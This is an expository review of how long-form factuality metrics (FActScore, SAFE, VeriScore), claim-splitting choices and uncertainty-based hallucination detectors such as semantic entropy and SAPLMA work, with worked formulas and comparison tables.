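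The choice of filter can change scores substantially. In the human-labelled version of FActScore, annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, for example because a search-based chatbot had copied in material about something else. The published scores match the label counts only if these irrelevant facts stay in the denominator. Removing them would raise the score of PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%.

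FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia as evidence, while SAFE and VeriScore search Google. VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with Wikipedia retrieval to save money and describes the effect as very small. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.82 for unsupported claims, which matter more for detecting hallucinations.

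The last step before scoring is to decide whether the evidence supports each claim. FActScore prompts a language model with the retrieved passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?". VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. Song and colleagues started with three verdicts (supported, contradicted and inconclusive) but merged the last two into "unsupported".

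| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | One piece of information per claim | FActScore's prompt, slightly extended | One event or state with its modifiers |
| Make claims stand alone | No | Separate rewriting step | Surrounding sentences supplied during extraction |
| Filter | None when automated | Relevance check after extraction | Extracts only verifiable claims |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
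| Score | Precision | F1 with a target length | F1 with a target length |

Scoring this way takes a lot of computation. Song and colleagues reported that SAFE takes 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4. Running their own method on commercial models cost $1,038 for 400 GPT-4o answers, or about $2.60 an answer. Min and colleagues had paid human annotators $4 per biography, so the saving was modest, although the texts differed. Song and colleagues then trained smaller open models to do the same work, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a further attempt to speed it up.

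### Precision, recall and length

For a single answer, FActScore is simply

precision = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims).

A text with 15 of 20 claims supported scores 0.75. A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it responds to. The definition rests on three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions fairly well. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, restates them. The second assumption is false for most answers that people act on.

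A model can also raise its precision by saying little. One safe sentence can score 1, and refusals don't count toward the score. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biography requests, compared with 0.5% for InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. Min and colleagues presume that declining helped ChatGPT's score, and they recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

SAFE adds recall. Since nobody has a list of everything an answer ought to contain, recall here means progress towards a target number of supported claims, K:

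recall = min(supported claims / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If K is 30, an answer with 15 supported claims has a recall of 0.5. If its precision is 0.75, its F1 is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. An answer with no supported claims gets zero.

The score depends heavily on K, which the evaluator has to choose. *HalluLens* (2025) quotes SAFE scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 when K is 64 and 66.4 when K is 178. On the same test, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1 of 73.5 when K was 64. A single answer with that precision and F1 would have a recall of about 0.61, or about 39 supported claims. Haiku seems to have lost points mostly because its answers were short.

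VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims per answer in each subject area, across the models being compared. Adding a few models that make many claims per answer can therefore lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* also calls its score VeriScore, but sets K to the median number of *supported* claims, which is easier to reach. If the median answer had 30 claims and the median number of supported claims was 24, the example answer would score 0.60 under the original rule and 0.68 under this one.

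A lower VeriScore can reflect shorter answers rather than less factual ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 with 16 sentences per answer, and the November version averaged 43.5 with 8.6. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to recall and consider it debatable whether longer answers deserve the extra credit. That credit is harder to justify when the question is short, and Min and colleagues found that facts later in an answer are less accurate.

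The worst case is an answer that repeats itself. Adding 20 restatements of true claims to the answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 raises its precision to 35/40, or 0.875. Recall reaches its maximum of 1, because 35 exceeds the target of 30. F1 rises from 0.6 to 0.93, even though the answer still contains the five errors and tells the reader nothing new.

A splitter can cause double counting by itself. SAFE split one sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house is a museum but not an outstanding one, two of these claims are true and two are false. Deleting every claim that another claim implies would stop the double counting, but it would leave only the most detailed of the four and remove the partial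 credit that motivated the splitting.

### Agreement with people

Min and colleagues tested their score on biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, chosen to vary in nationality, profession and fame. InstructGPT split each biography into facts, one group of annotators corrected the splits, and a different group labelled each fact. Two people labelled the same facts for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies, 90% in ChatGPT's and 88% in PerplexityAI's. These rates are high, though they include agreement by chance.

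The annotators agreed on whether facts were supported, which is a weaker standard than truth. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the PerplexityAI facts labelled unsupported. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact. In seven more, the fact was missing from a page that should have mentioned it, such as a film role absent from both the actress's page and the film's. Five facts were subjective, and three were annotator errors.

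The automated version has a reported error rate below 2%. This is the gap between the estimated and the human score for a whole set of biographies, so wrongly accepting one fact and wrongly rejecting another cancel out. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for several verifiers. The second Llama verifier also requires another model, drawing on the source text, to assign a high probability to the words of the fact.

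| Verifier | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's | PerplexityAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Llama with retrieval | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama with retrieval and word likelihood | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

No single verifier comes within 2 points of the human score in all three columns. On InstructGPT's biographies, a coin flip comes closer to the human score than Llama with retrieval does, because the human score happens to be near 50%. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than Llama did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. Because these mistakes all raise the score, its totals could be further off. A small gap may be enough for ranking models, since the two best verifiers' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies. Identifying which sentences to distrust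 requires accuracy on individual facts, and therefore a different choice of verifier.

SAFE's validation used the same biographies, so Song and colleagues question whether it generalises. Biographies are unusually easy to split into claims and look up, and good agreement on them is therefore rather weak evidence of good agreement on answers about, for example, tax law or nutrition.

VeriScore's own human studies cover more kinds of text. Three annotators compared its claims with SAFE's on 120 texts from eight sources, including web pages, Reddit posts and stories, and chose SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, then told the annotators to prefer the list with the least unverifiable content. SAFE might still have lost with the check, but probably by a smaller margin.

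In the more informative study of verdicts, annotators labelled 320 claims extracted by GPT-4, using the search results that the system would see. Three people labelled 50 of the claims, and all three agreed on 82% of them. The annotators found 176 claims supported, 135 inconclusive and nine contradicted. VeriScore would count the 144 inconclusive and contradicted claims as unsupported, although only about 6% of them were contradicted.

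Many of the others were just hard to look up. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results never mentioned stuffed tigers and that era together. Song and colleagues accept that their system often can't tell whether such a claim is a hallucination. A low VeriScore may therefore mean that a model makes things up, or that it makes claims that search snippets neither confirm nor refute.

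### How the split changes the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, compared several ways of splitting texts into claims while keeping the texts and the verifier fixed. The texts were biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 models. Most of the splitting methods were prompts for a language model. One prompt used examples that Wanner and colleagues had split by hand following Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, the idea that complex propositions consist of simple ones about a property of a thing or a relation between things. Another method, PredPatt, took claims from the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a language model then turned them into fluent English.

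| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | FActScore | FActScore after removing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% | 35.6% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| Prompt from WiCE, an entailment dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% | 37.2% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% | 37.0% |
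| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% | 27.6% |

Scores for the same biographies range from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the method used to split the text into claims. Nearly all of that range comes from PredPatt, which is a bad splitter for this purpose. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Scores from the methods that prompt a language model differ by only 2.3 points, even though one produces more than twice as many claims as another.

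Differences of that size can still reverse the order of two models with close scores. With FActScore's prompt, Alpaca 7B beats Vicuna 7B by 36.9% to 35.2%. With the WiCE prompt, Vicuna wins by 34.0% to 33.7%. Anyone who publishes a ranking based on such margins should at least repeat it with another splitter.

To compare splitters, Wanner and colleagues propose DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support. The Russell-style prompt scores highest, at 42.3, and the WiCE prompt lowest, at 20.0. The measure leaves out invented claims, because the original sentence doesn't support them, but it counts repeated ones. A splitter that produced the four Longwood House claims would get credit for all four, so a high DecompScore can reflect thoroughness or repetition. Wanner and colleagues also inspected two sentences by hand and found that FActScore's prompt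 often restates a claim with one detail added, while their own prompt separates the details better.

They also recommend deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, so that a model isn't penalized for claims the splitter introduced. This is sensible and takes little effort, but scores from language-model prompts still differ by up to 2.4 points afterward. The effect is also surprisingly large with the WiCE prompt. The filter removes only 0.2 claims out of about 20 per biography, which could raise the overall share of supported claims by about a third of a point, yet the average score rises by 4.2. This is probably because a very short text counts as much as a full biography in the average. The data include refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", and removing the few claims that a splitter extracts from one of these can change its score completely.

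One recent check suggests that splitters have improved since then. *VetScore* (2026), a scoring system for veterinary answers, includes a manual review of 120 passages and their splits. Eleven had problems. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two contained an unresolved reference, and one included an uninformative claim. None invented or omitted anything. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed the scores of those eleven passages by 0.07 on average, and the average change across all 120 was 0.006. Bad splitting may therefore now have little effect on a system's average score, though it affects the scores of the badly split passages more.

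### True parts of a false claim

A more stubborn problem arises even when each claim is a fair extract from the sentence. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" is false, because her second prize was in chemistry. But a splitter could turn the sentence into these claims:

- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
- Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics.

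All three claims are true, so the sentence gets a perfect score. The error was in the connection between "two" and "physics", and splitting the sentence removed that connection. The filter that Wanner and colleagues recommend wouldn't catch this, because it only tests whether the sentence implies each claim, and it does. To catch the error, a system would also have to test whether the claims together imply the sentence, which they don't.

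Song and colleagues found a natural example in the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether one solidified the other. Claims about causes, comparisons and influence often depend on such a connection, and they are common outside biographies. FActScore's claims average seven words, while those that VeriScore extracted from answers to "explain it like I'm five" questions average 12. Keeping a claim whole preserves the connection, but Song and colleagues found that long claims are more likely to be judged inconclusive.

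The obvious alternative is to put context back into the small claims. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze point out in *DnDScore* that this works against the splitting, since one step isolates a fact and the other adds more information around it. If "She moved to Paris" becomes "Marie Curie, the physicist born in Warsaw, moved to Paris", the claim is clear but contains two more facts. If a verifier rejects it, any of the three could be the reason. If the system adds a wrong birthplace to ten claims, that one error may be counted ten times.

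*The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a way round this in which the claim stays short, but the verifier checks it a second time alongside the whole original sentence. This could work for the Curie example, since the phrase "two Nobel Prizes in physics" might help the verifier identify what "two" refers to. In the experiments, the benefit depended on the splitter. One splitter forced every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how), which broke short claims into fragments that made little sense alone. The second check repaired some of this damage. With ordinary atomic facts there was less damage, and the second check mainly changed how readily the system accepted claims.

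The instructions for that atomic-fact splitter required every name, number, date, place and modifier to appear in some fact, with nothing added or dropped. The three true claims about Curie arguably satisfy the rule about names and numbers, since "Warsaw", "two" and "physics" all appear in them. But they omit a relation between words, which is harder to specify in a list of required items.

### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

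Splitting a long answer into claims is clearly useful because it shows readers which parts to distrust. It is less clear whether splitting a sentence makes a verifier more accurate. Researchers usually test this by checking the parts separately and accepting the sentence only if all of them pass.

If a verifier judges 95% of individual parts correctly and its errors are independent, a true sentence with four parts passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The system therefore wrongly rejects almost one in five such sentences. If one of the four parts is false, the sentence passes with probability 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 0.04. Compared with a verifier that is 95% accurate on whole sentences, splitting causes many more false alarms and catches only slightly more errors. Splitting is worthwhile only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole.

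Research on the WiCE dataset found that splitting claims into smaller facts improved verification with NLI models, according to the summary in *CREDENCE* (2026). But *MiniCheck* (2024), which compares claims with a supplied document, reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for smaller specialised checkers. Since a claim typically splits into two to four facts, checking them separately also takes two to four times as much computation. *MiniCheck* advises against splitting until someone shows that it clearly improves accuracy.

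Splitting a claim may help less when the document is supplied, because the checker sees the same text either way. When a system has to search, it can use each part as a separate query and retrieve evidence for that part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tests this on real claims from social media, with evidence that annotators matched to each part. Splitting helped when the verifier received the matched evidence for each part. Otherwise it did not improve the results, or made them worse. This would explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies, although a deployed system has no annotators to match the evidence.

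*Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that accuracy fell when claims about numbers were split into yes-or-no questions before a language model reasoned about them. Some of the questions concerned side issues, and the model's reasoning shifted towards those. The paper also tests a method that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. These already covered different aspects of the claim, so splitting could add little. Stronger models may generally need less of this help, which would fit the near-zero result for GPT-4.

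Other researchers train the splitter instead of relying on a fixed prompt. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed policy works poorly when some sentences contain far more facts than others. Its splitter learns how finely to divide a claim by trial and error, with the verifier's confidence as the reward. According to *CREDENCE*, the result shows that the best level of detail depends on the verifier. The reward is a little worrying because confidence isn't accuracy, and a splitter could learn to produce claims that are easy to be confident about, such as "Longwood House is a place".

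*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also trains the splitter to suit its verifier, and requires each claim to be objectively verifiable. According to *CREDENCE*, the method raised macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts, by 6.24 points in the best case. A splitter fitted to one verifier may need retraining when the verifier is replaced, which happens often as new models are released.

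### Choosing the level of detail

Qi and colleagues argue that no single level of detail is optimal. In a medical summary, writing "50mg" for "15mg" could hurt someone, so a detector has to check individual quantities. In a story, the coherence of whole sentences may matter more than the accuracy of any claim. They note that checking small claims locates errors more precisely but can miss sentence-level errors of meaning and misleading implications. The findings on splitting mostly support their view and indicate that the choice also depends on the verifier and the available evidence.

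Their dosage example also shows a problem that finer splitting can't solve. If a summary contains 20 claims and only the dose is wrong, its precision is 0.95, the same as if the only error were a misspelt street name. FActScore assumes the two errors matter equally. *VetScore* instead weights claims by risk, which seems right for medicine, but someone then has to decide how many harmless errors equal one dangerous one.

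One argument for small units doesn't depend on the application. Qi and colleagues cite research in which human raters judged faithfulness more consistently on finer pieces of text. Researchers test detectors against human labels, so small claims may be worth using for labelling even where a detector does better with whole sentences.

Qi and colleagues would like future systems to work at several levels and adjust to the task. They don't specify how a system should choose a level, and the trained splitters are optimised more for what is easy to verify than for what readers need. At least for short texts, a system could do a modest version of this without solving that problem, by checking the parts to locate errors and the whole sentence to see whether the parts fit together. The Curie sentence would then get four verdicts instead of three, and only the fourth, on the whole sentence, could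 catch the mistake.

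## Detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty

Checkers that compare claims with evidence must first find the evidence, and their errors often come from that search. Uncertainty methods need no search engine or database. They compute a score from the model that wrote the answer, on the theory that a model tends to make mistakes where it is uncertain. Kang and colleagues cite research showing that uncertain models tend to produce plausible false answers rather than indicate that they have no good answer. If so, a measure of uncertainty should detect many of these errors.

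*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same case and stresses the practical uses of an uncertainty score. A reader can look up the doubtful answers, and a robot that uses a language model to plan its actions can stop and ask for help. Qi and colleagues describe uncertainty and consistency as proxies. Neither is the same as truth, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

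Uncertainty also doesn't always indicate an error. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. For example, no amount of training would let a model answer "What will the temperature be tomorrow?" with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For example, when Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, it answered 6 instead of 5. A detector needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, but most scores mix the two, so a model can appear unable to answer "Name a French city" when the question simply has many good answers.

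### What a detector can see

Kang and colleagues call methods black-box if they need only the text of the answers, gray-box if they need the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word), and white-box if they use the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Shorinwa and colleagues use only two labels and count token probabilities as white-box, so a method that uses them is gray-box in one review and white-box in the other.

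The methods available often depend on how much access one has to the model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can ask it the same question repeatedly. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reports that most current programming interfaces also return the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. Reading a model's internal states generally requires running it on one's own computers, which rules out most leading commercial models.

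| Family | Example | What it reads | Answers it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Length-normalised probability | Token probabilities | One |
| Agreement | SelfCheckGPT | Text | Several |
| | Semantic entropy | Text, sometimes token probabilities | Several |
| Internal states | SAPLMA | Internal states | One |
| | EigenScore | Internal states | Several |
| | Semantic entropy probes | Internal states | One, after training |
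| Self-report | P(True) | Token probabilities | One, plus a follow-up question |
| | Stated confidence | Text | One, plus a follow-up question |

Kang and colleagues classify P(True) as a black-box method, but it uses the probabilities of the words "True" and "False", so it can't be used with a service that returns only text.

### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. This penalises long answers. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, slightly less than a one-token answer with a probability of 0.6. Length normalisation corrects this by averaging the logarithms:

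score = (1/L) × Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens),

where L is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Converting the averages back to probabilities gives 0.9 for the five-token answer and 0.6 for the short one. Perplexity, an older measure, is 1 divided by this averaged probability, so it puts answers in the same order of suspicion.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on an important token. Suppose a ten-token sentence about Marie Curie contains a year with a probability of 0.2 and nine other tokens at 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.84, which looks safe even if the year is wrong. Some methods instead use the probability of the least likely token. MARS, which Kang and colleagues tested, gives more weight to the tokens that contribute most to answering the question.

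A further problem is that each token's probability is conditional on the earlier tokens. Once a model has written a wrong name, the words that follow may all be very likely given that name. Similarly, if a model reasons at length before answering and its reasoning has already reached "42", it will repeat "42" with a probability near 1, even if the steps were unreliable. UQAC, a method from Kang and colleagues, traces the final answer back to the parts of the reasoning it depended on and includes their probabilities in the confidence estimate.

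Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model may assign a high probability to Paris as the capital of France but split it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each wording has a lower probability than the answer itself.

A variant suits summaries and other text based on a source. For each token, it divides the probability without the source by the probability with it, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the source raises a word's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the word contributes log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1. A low average suggests that the source supports the text. A word that is equally likely without the source contributes 0 and may come from the model's memory, although common words such as "the" also score near 0.

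### Agreement among samples

A model usually picks its next token partly at random, so asking it the same question again can give a different answer. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples further answers and checks whether they agree with the first. One version fits a simple word-frequency model to all the answers and computes how likely the original answer is under it. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework with a similar component, estimates the probability of a word t as

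p(t) = (count of t + k) / (total words + k × number of different words),

with k set to 1. Suppose a model first answers "1903" and then gives "1911" four times. There are five words in all and two different ones, so "1903" gets 2/7, or 0.29, and "1911" gets 5/7, or 0.71. The first answer now looks doubtful. But counting words treats "1911" and "nineteen eleven" as a disagreement, and it barely registers an added "not". Another version of SelfCheckGPT compares the answers with an NLI model instead.

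Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced the same year, deals with wording more directly. The system samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning. It puts two answers in one group, or cluster, if an NLI model finds that each entails the other. It then computes the entropy of the clusters, using the formula that Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give:

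semantic entropy = −Σ P(cluster) × ln P(cluster).

The probability of a cluster can be its share of the samples or a sum computed from the token probabilities of its answers. Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. Using shares, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether they are right or wrong. Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples.

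Kang and colleagues print a different formula for semantic entropy, the unweighted average of −ln P over the clusters, so a cluster with one answer counts as much as a cluster of seven. With the same shares, this formula gives 1.42 instead of 0.80, and it can reverse which of two questions ranks as more uncertain.

| Ten answers in clusters of | Entropy of the shares | Average of −ln P over clusters |
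|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 | 1.42 |

The averaged formula assigns more uncertainty to a model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten than to one that splits evenly between two answers. Elsewhere in their review, Kang and colleagues use the ordinary entropy of shares for Self-Detection, which rephrases the question before sampling. They ran their experiments with the TruthTorchLM software library, so they may not have tested the formula as printed. Anyone who implements semantic entropy from their review should check it against the original method.

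*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) developed the approach further. It aimed to detect confabulations, which it defined as arbitrary wrong answers, even on new questions to which people might not know the answer. Confabulations are only a subset of hallucinations and exclude errors that a model repeats every time. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, reports that semantic entropy consistently beat token-level confidence at finding errors, both in question answering and in longer texts, and that declining to answer the high-entropy questions raised accuracy on the rest. The performance results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models of early 2024 are several generations old.

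Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. In the example with clusters of 7, 2 and 1, the majority answer and the answer that appeared only once both score 0.80, although most people would trust the majority answer more. Kang and colleagues describe methods that score individual answers. Semantic density, for example, gives an answer a high score if it is close in meaning to other likely answers.

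Clustering also requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. Other methods build a graph in which each answer is a point and each link is weighted by how similar the two answers are. One score computed from this graph is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of a matrix that describes the graph, which works as a soft count of meanings. If all similarities are either 0 or 1, the score is 3 for the clusters of 7, 2 and 1, and 1 for ten identical answers. Partial similarities give values in between.

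### Temperature, sample size and cost

All of these agreement scores depend on how the system samples. Temperature is a setting that controls the randomness. At 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, lower values favour the likeliest tokens, and higher values even out the odds. (Shorinwa and colleagues describe a temperature below 1 as a way to add randomness, which is backward.)

Sampling temperature changes a model's measured uncertainty without changing what the model knows. Suppose a model has three possible one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. The entropy is 0.80 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to 0.35. At 2, it rises to 1.02. As Kang and colleagues point out, answers sampled at a low temperature may agree because of the setting rather than because the model has reliable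 knowledge. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore won't carry over to another, and two papers that use different temperatures have tested slightly different detectors. Raising the temperature exposes more disagreement, but too much randomness would produce disagreement about everything.

The entropy estimate also depends on the number of samples. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, five samples will all agree in 33% of cases and ten samples in 11%. The estimated entropy is then 0, even though the model gives a different answer 20% of the time. Shorinwa and colleagues criticise many studies for not properly examining how many samples a reliable score requires.

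Drawing more samples takes more computation. Shapiro and colleagues count 20 extra answers for the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, on top of the comparisons themselves. Sorting answers into clusters can also take many comparisons. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so checking entailment in both directions takes up to 90 comparisons, and 20 answers take up to 380. If the system scores each claim separately, as Kang and colleagues recommend, the work also grows with the number of claims. A biography with 30 claims would need 300 further answers at ten samples per claim.

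### Internal states

Internal-state methods are designed to get a similar signal with less computation. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. If hidden states for correct and incorrect answers tend to differ, a small classifier can learn to tell them apart.

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023, trains such a classifier on true and false sentences about several topics. Kang and colleagues write it as

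score = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state from one chosen layer, w and b are numbers that the classifier learns, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. That formula has only one step, while SAPLMA's classifier is a small neural network with several. Once someone has trained it, the detector needs only one answer, but it does need labelled examples, and usually new ones for each language model.

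EigenScore needs no labels. It samples several answers, takes the hidden state of each answer's last token from a middle layer, and measures how far these states spread out:

EigenScore = (1/B) × Σ log λ,

where B is the number of answers and the λs are the eigenvalues of a matrix that records how similar the hidden states are, with a small constant added to each. In an idealised case, answers with the same meaning have identical hidden states of length 1, and answers with different meanings have states at right angles. Ten identical answers then produce one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 0. If the constant is 0.001, the score is about −6.0. The clusters of 7, 2 and 1 produce eigenvalues of 7, 2 and 1 and seven of 0, for a score of about −4.6. The higher score indicates more disagreement, as with semantic entropy, but no separate model has to decide which answers mean the same. The drawback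 is that EigenScore needs both repeated sampling and access to the model's internals.

Semantic entropy probes combine the two approaches. The developer computes semantic entropy for a set of training questions, sorts them into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, and trains a linear classifier to predict the group from a hidden state. The formula is the same as SAPLMA's, but the labels come from sampling, so nobody has to decide which answers are true. After training, the probe needs only one pass through the model. It can't be expected to detect errors that semantic entropy misses, because it learns to predict entropy rather than correctness.

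Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, gives a signal for work with a source. Lookback Lens computes how much attention a model gives to the source and to its own new text:

lookback ratio = attention to source / (attention to source + attention to new text).

It does this for every attention head and trains a classifier on the ratios. A summary that the model writes with little attention to the source may well contain information that isn't in the source.

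### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask. For P(True), the system shows the model a question with its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is

P(True) = P(next token is "True" | question, answer, request to judge it).

Shorinwa and colleagues cite research finding that models' probabilities were well calibrated on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, and that larger models were better calibrated. These formats avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways.

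In the stated-confidence method, the model writes its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, but the numbers are often poor estimates of the probability that an answer is correct. Shorinwa and colleagues report that models mostly choose values between 80 and 100, often multiples of five. Larger models are also overconfident, but less so. In one of their examples, a model gives a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, then states that it is "100% confident". In another, they asked GPT-4o mini for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, probably a fictional person, and it named a book that doesn't seem to exist. Asked how confident it was, it responded with an apology and the name of a real book by somebody else.

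Stated confidence can rank answers well even when it is poorly calibrated. Shorinwa and colleagues cite one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token probabilities, and others in which methods based on token probabilities did better. The results probably depend on the prompt, the model and the type of question.

It is also possible to combine self-report with agreement. A 2024 method by Chen and Mueller, BS Detector, computes

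confidence = β × agreement + (1 − β) × self-assessment,

where the model's self-assessment counts as 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". With β at 0.7, an agreement of 0.8 and a verdict of "not sure", the confidence is 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. The agreement part can then lower the score of a model that always calls itself correct.

### How the methods compare

Kang and colleagues tested the methods with LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and the biography task from FActScore. The table gives the AUROC for ten of the methods. A dash means the method needs internal states, which GPT-4o-mini doesn't make available.

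| Method | LLaMA: trivia | LLaMA: maths | LLaMA: biographies | GPT: trivia | GPT: maths | GPT: biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS (trained, token probabilities) | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.640 |
| SAPLMA (trained, internal states) | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 | – | – | – |
| MARS (token probabilities) | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.660 | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.655 |
| SAR (weighted probabilities, several samples) | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.674 | 0.835 | 0.764 | 0.671 |
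| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| Eccentricity (similarity graph) | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.671 |
| Self-Detection (rephrased questions) | 0.780 | 0.556 | 0.687 | 0.799 | 0.736 | 0.671 |
| EigenScore | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.636 | – | – | – |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.658 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |

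On short answers from LLaMA, the two trained methods, SAPLMA and LARS, did best. SAPLMA beat semantic entropy by 0.05 on trivia and 0.12 on maths, a substantial gain for a detector that doesn't need extra samples. LARS, a small trained model that takes the question, the answer and its token probabilities as input, did slightly better than SAPLMA. Differences of 0.01 between methods are too small to mean much with 1,000 questions. Kang and colleagues name SAR as the best of the other methods for LLaMA on both trivia and maths. On trivia, SAR leads those methods on prediction-rejection ratio, but Eccentricity has a slightly higher AUROC.

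The biographies are a much harder test. All 15 methods that Kang and colleagues tried on LLaMA's biographies had AUROCs between 0.636 and 0.698, and SAPLMA came 13th. Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.682 means that it puts about a third of the pairs of right and wrong claims in the wrong order. This ranking might help an editor decide what to check first, but it's not accurate enough for a system that deletes claims automatically.

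Stated confidence was the best method on biographies for both models, despite being the easiest to set up, but it was among the weakest on maths. P(True) did far better on GPT-4o-mini's maths answers than on LLaMA's, perhaps because a model has to be fairly good at maths to recognise its own mistakes. The highest AUROC in the comparison, 0.933 on GPT-4o-mini's maths answers, came from a method that uses other language models, so it doesn't really measure the model's own uncertainty.

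Both models were released in 2024 and were small even then. Their results provide little evidence of how well these detectors would work on the leading models of 2026, which make fewer simple mistakes and often reason at length before answering. Kang and colleagues also left out a second part of the original EigenScore method, which adjusts the model's activations, so their result may understate how well the method works.

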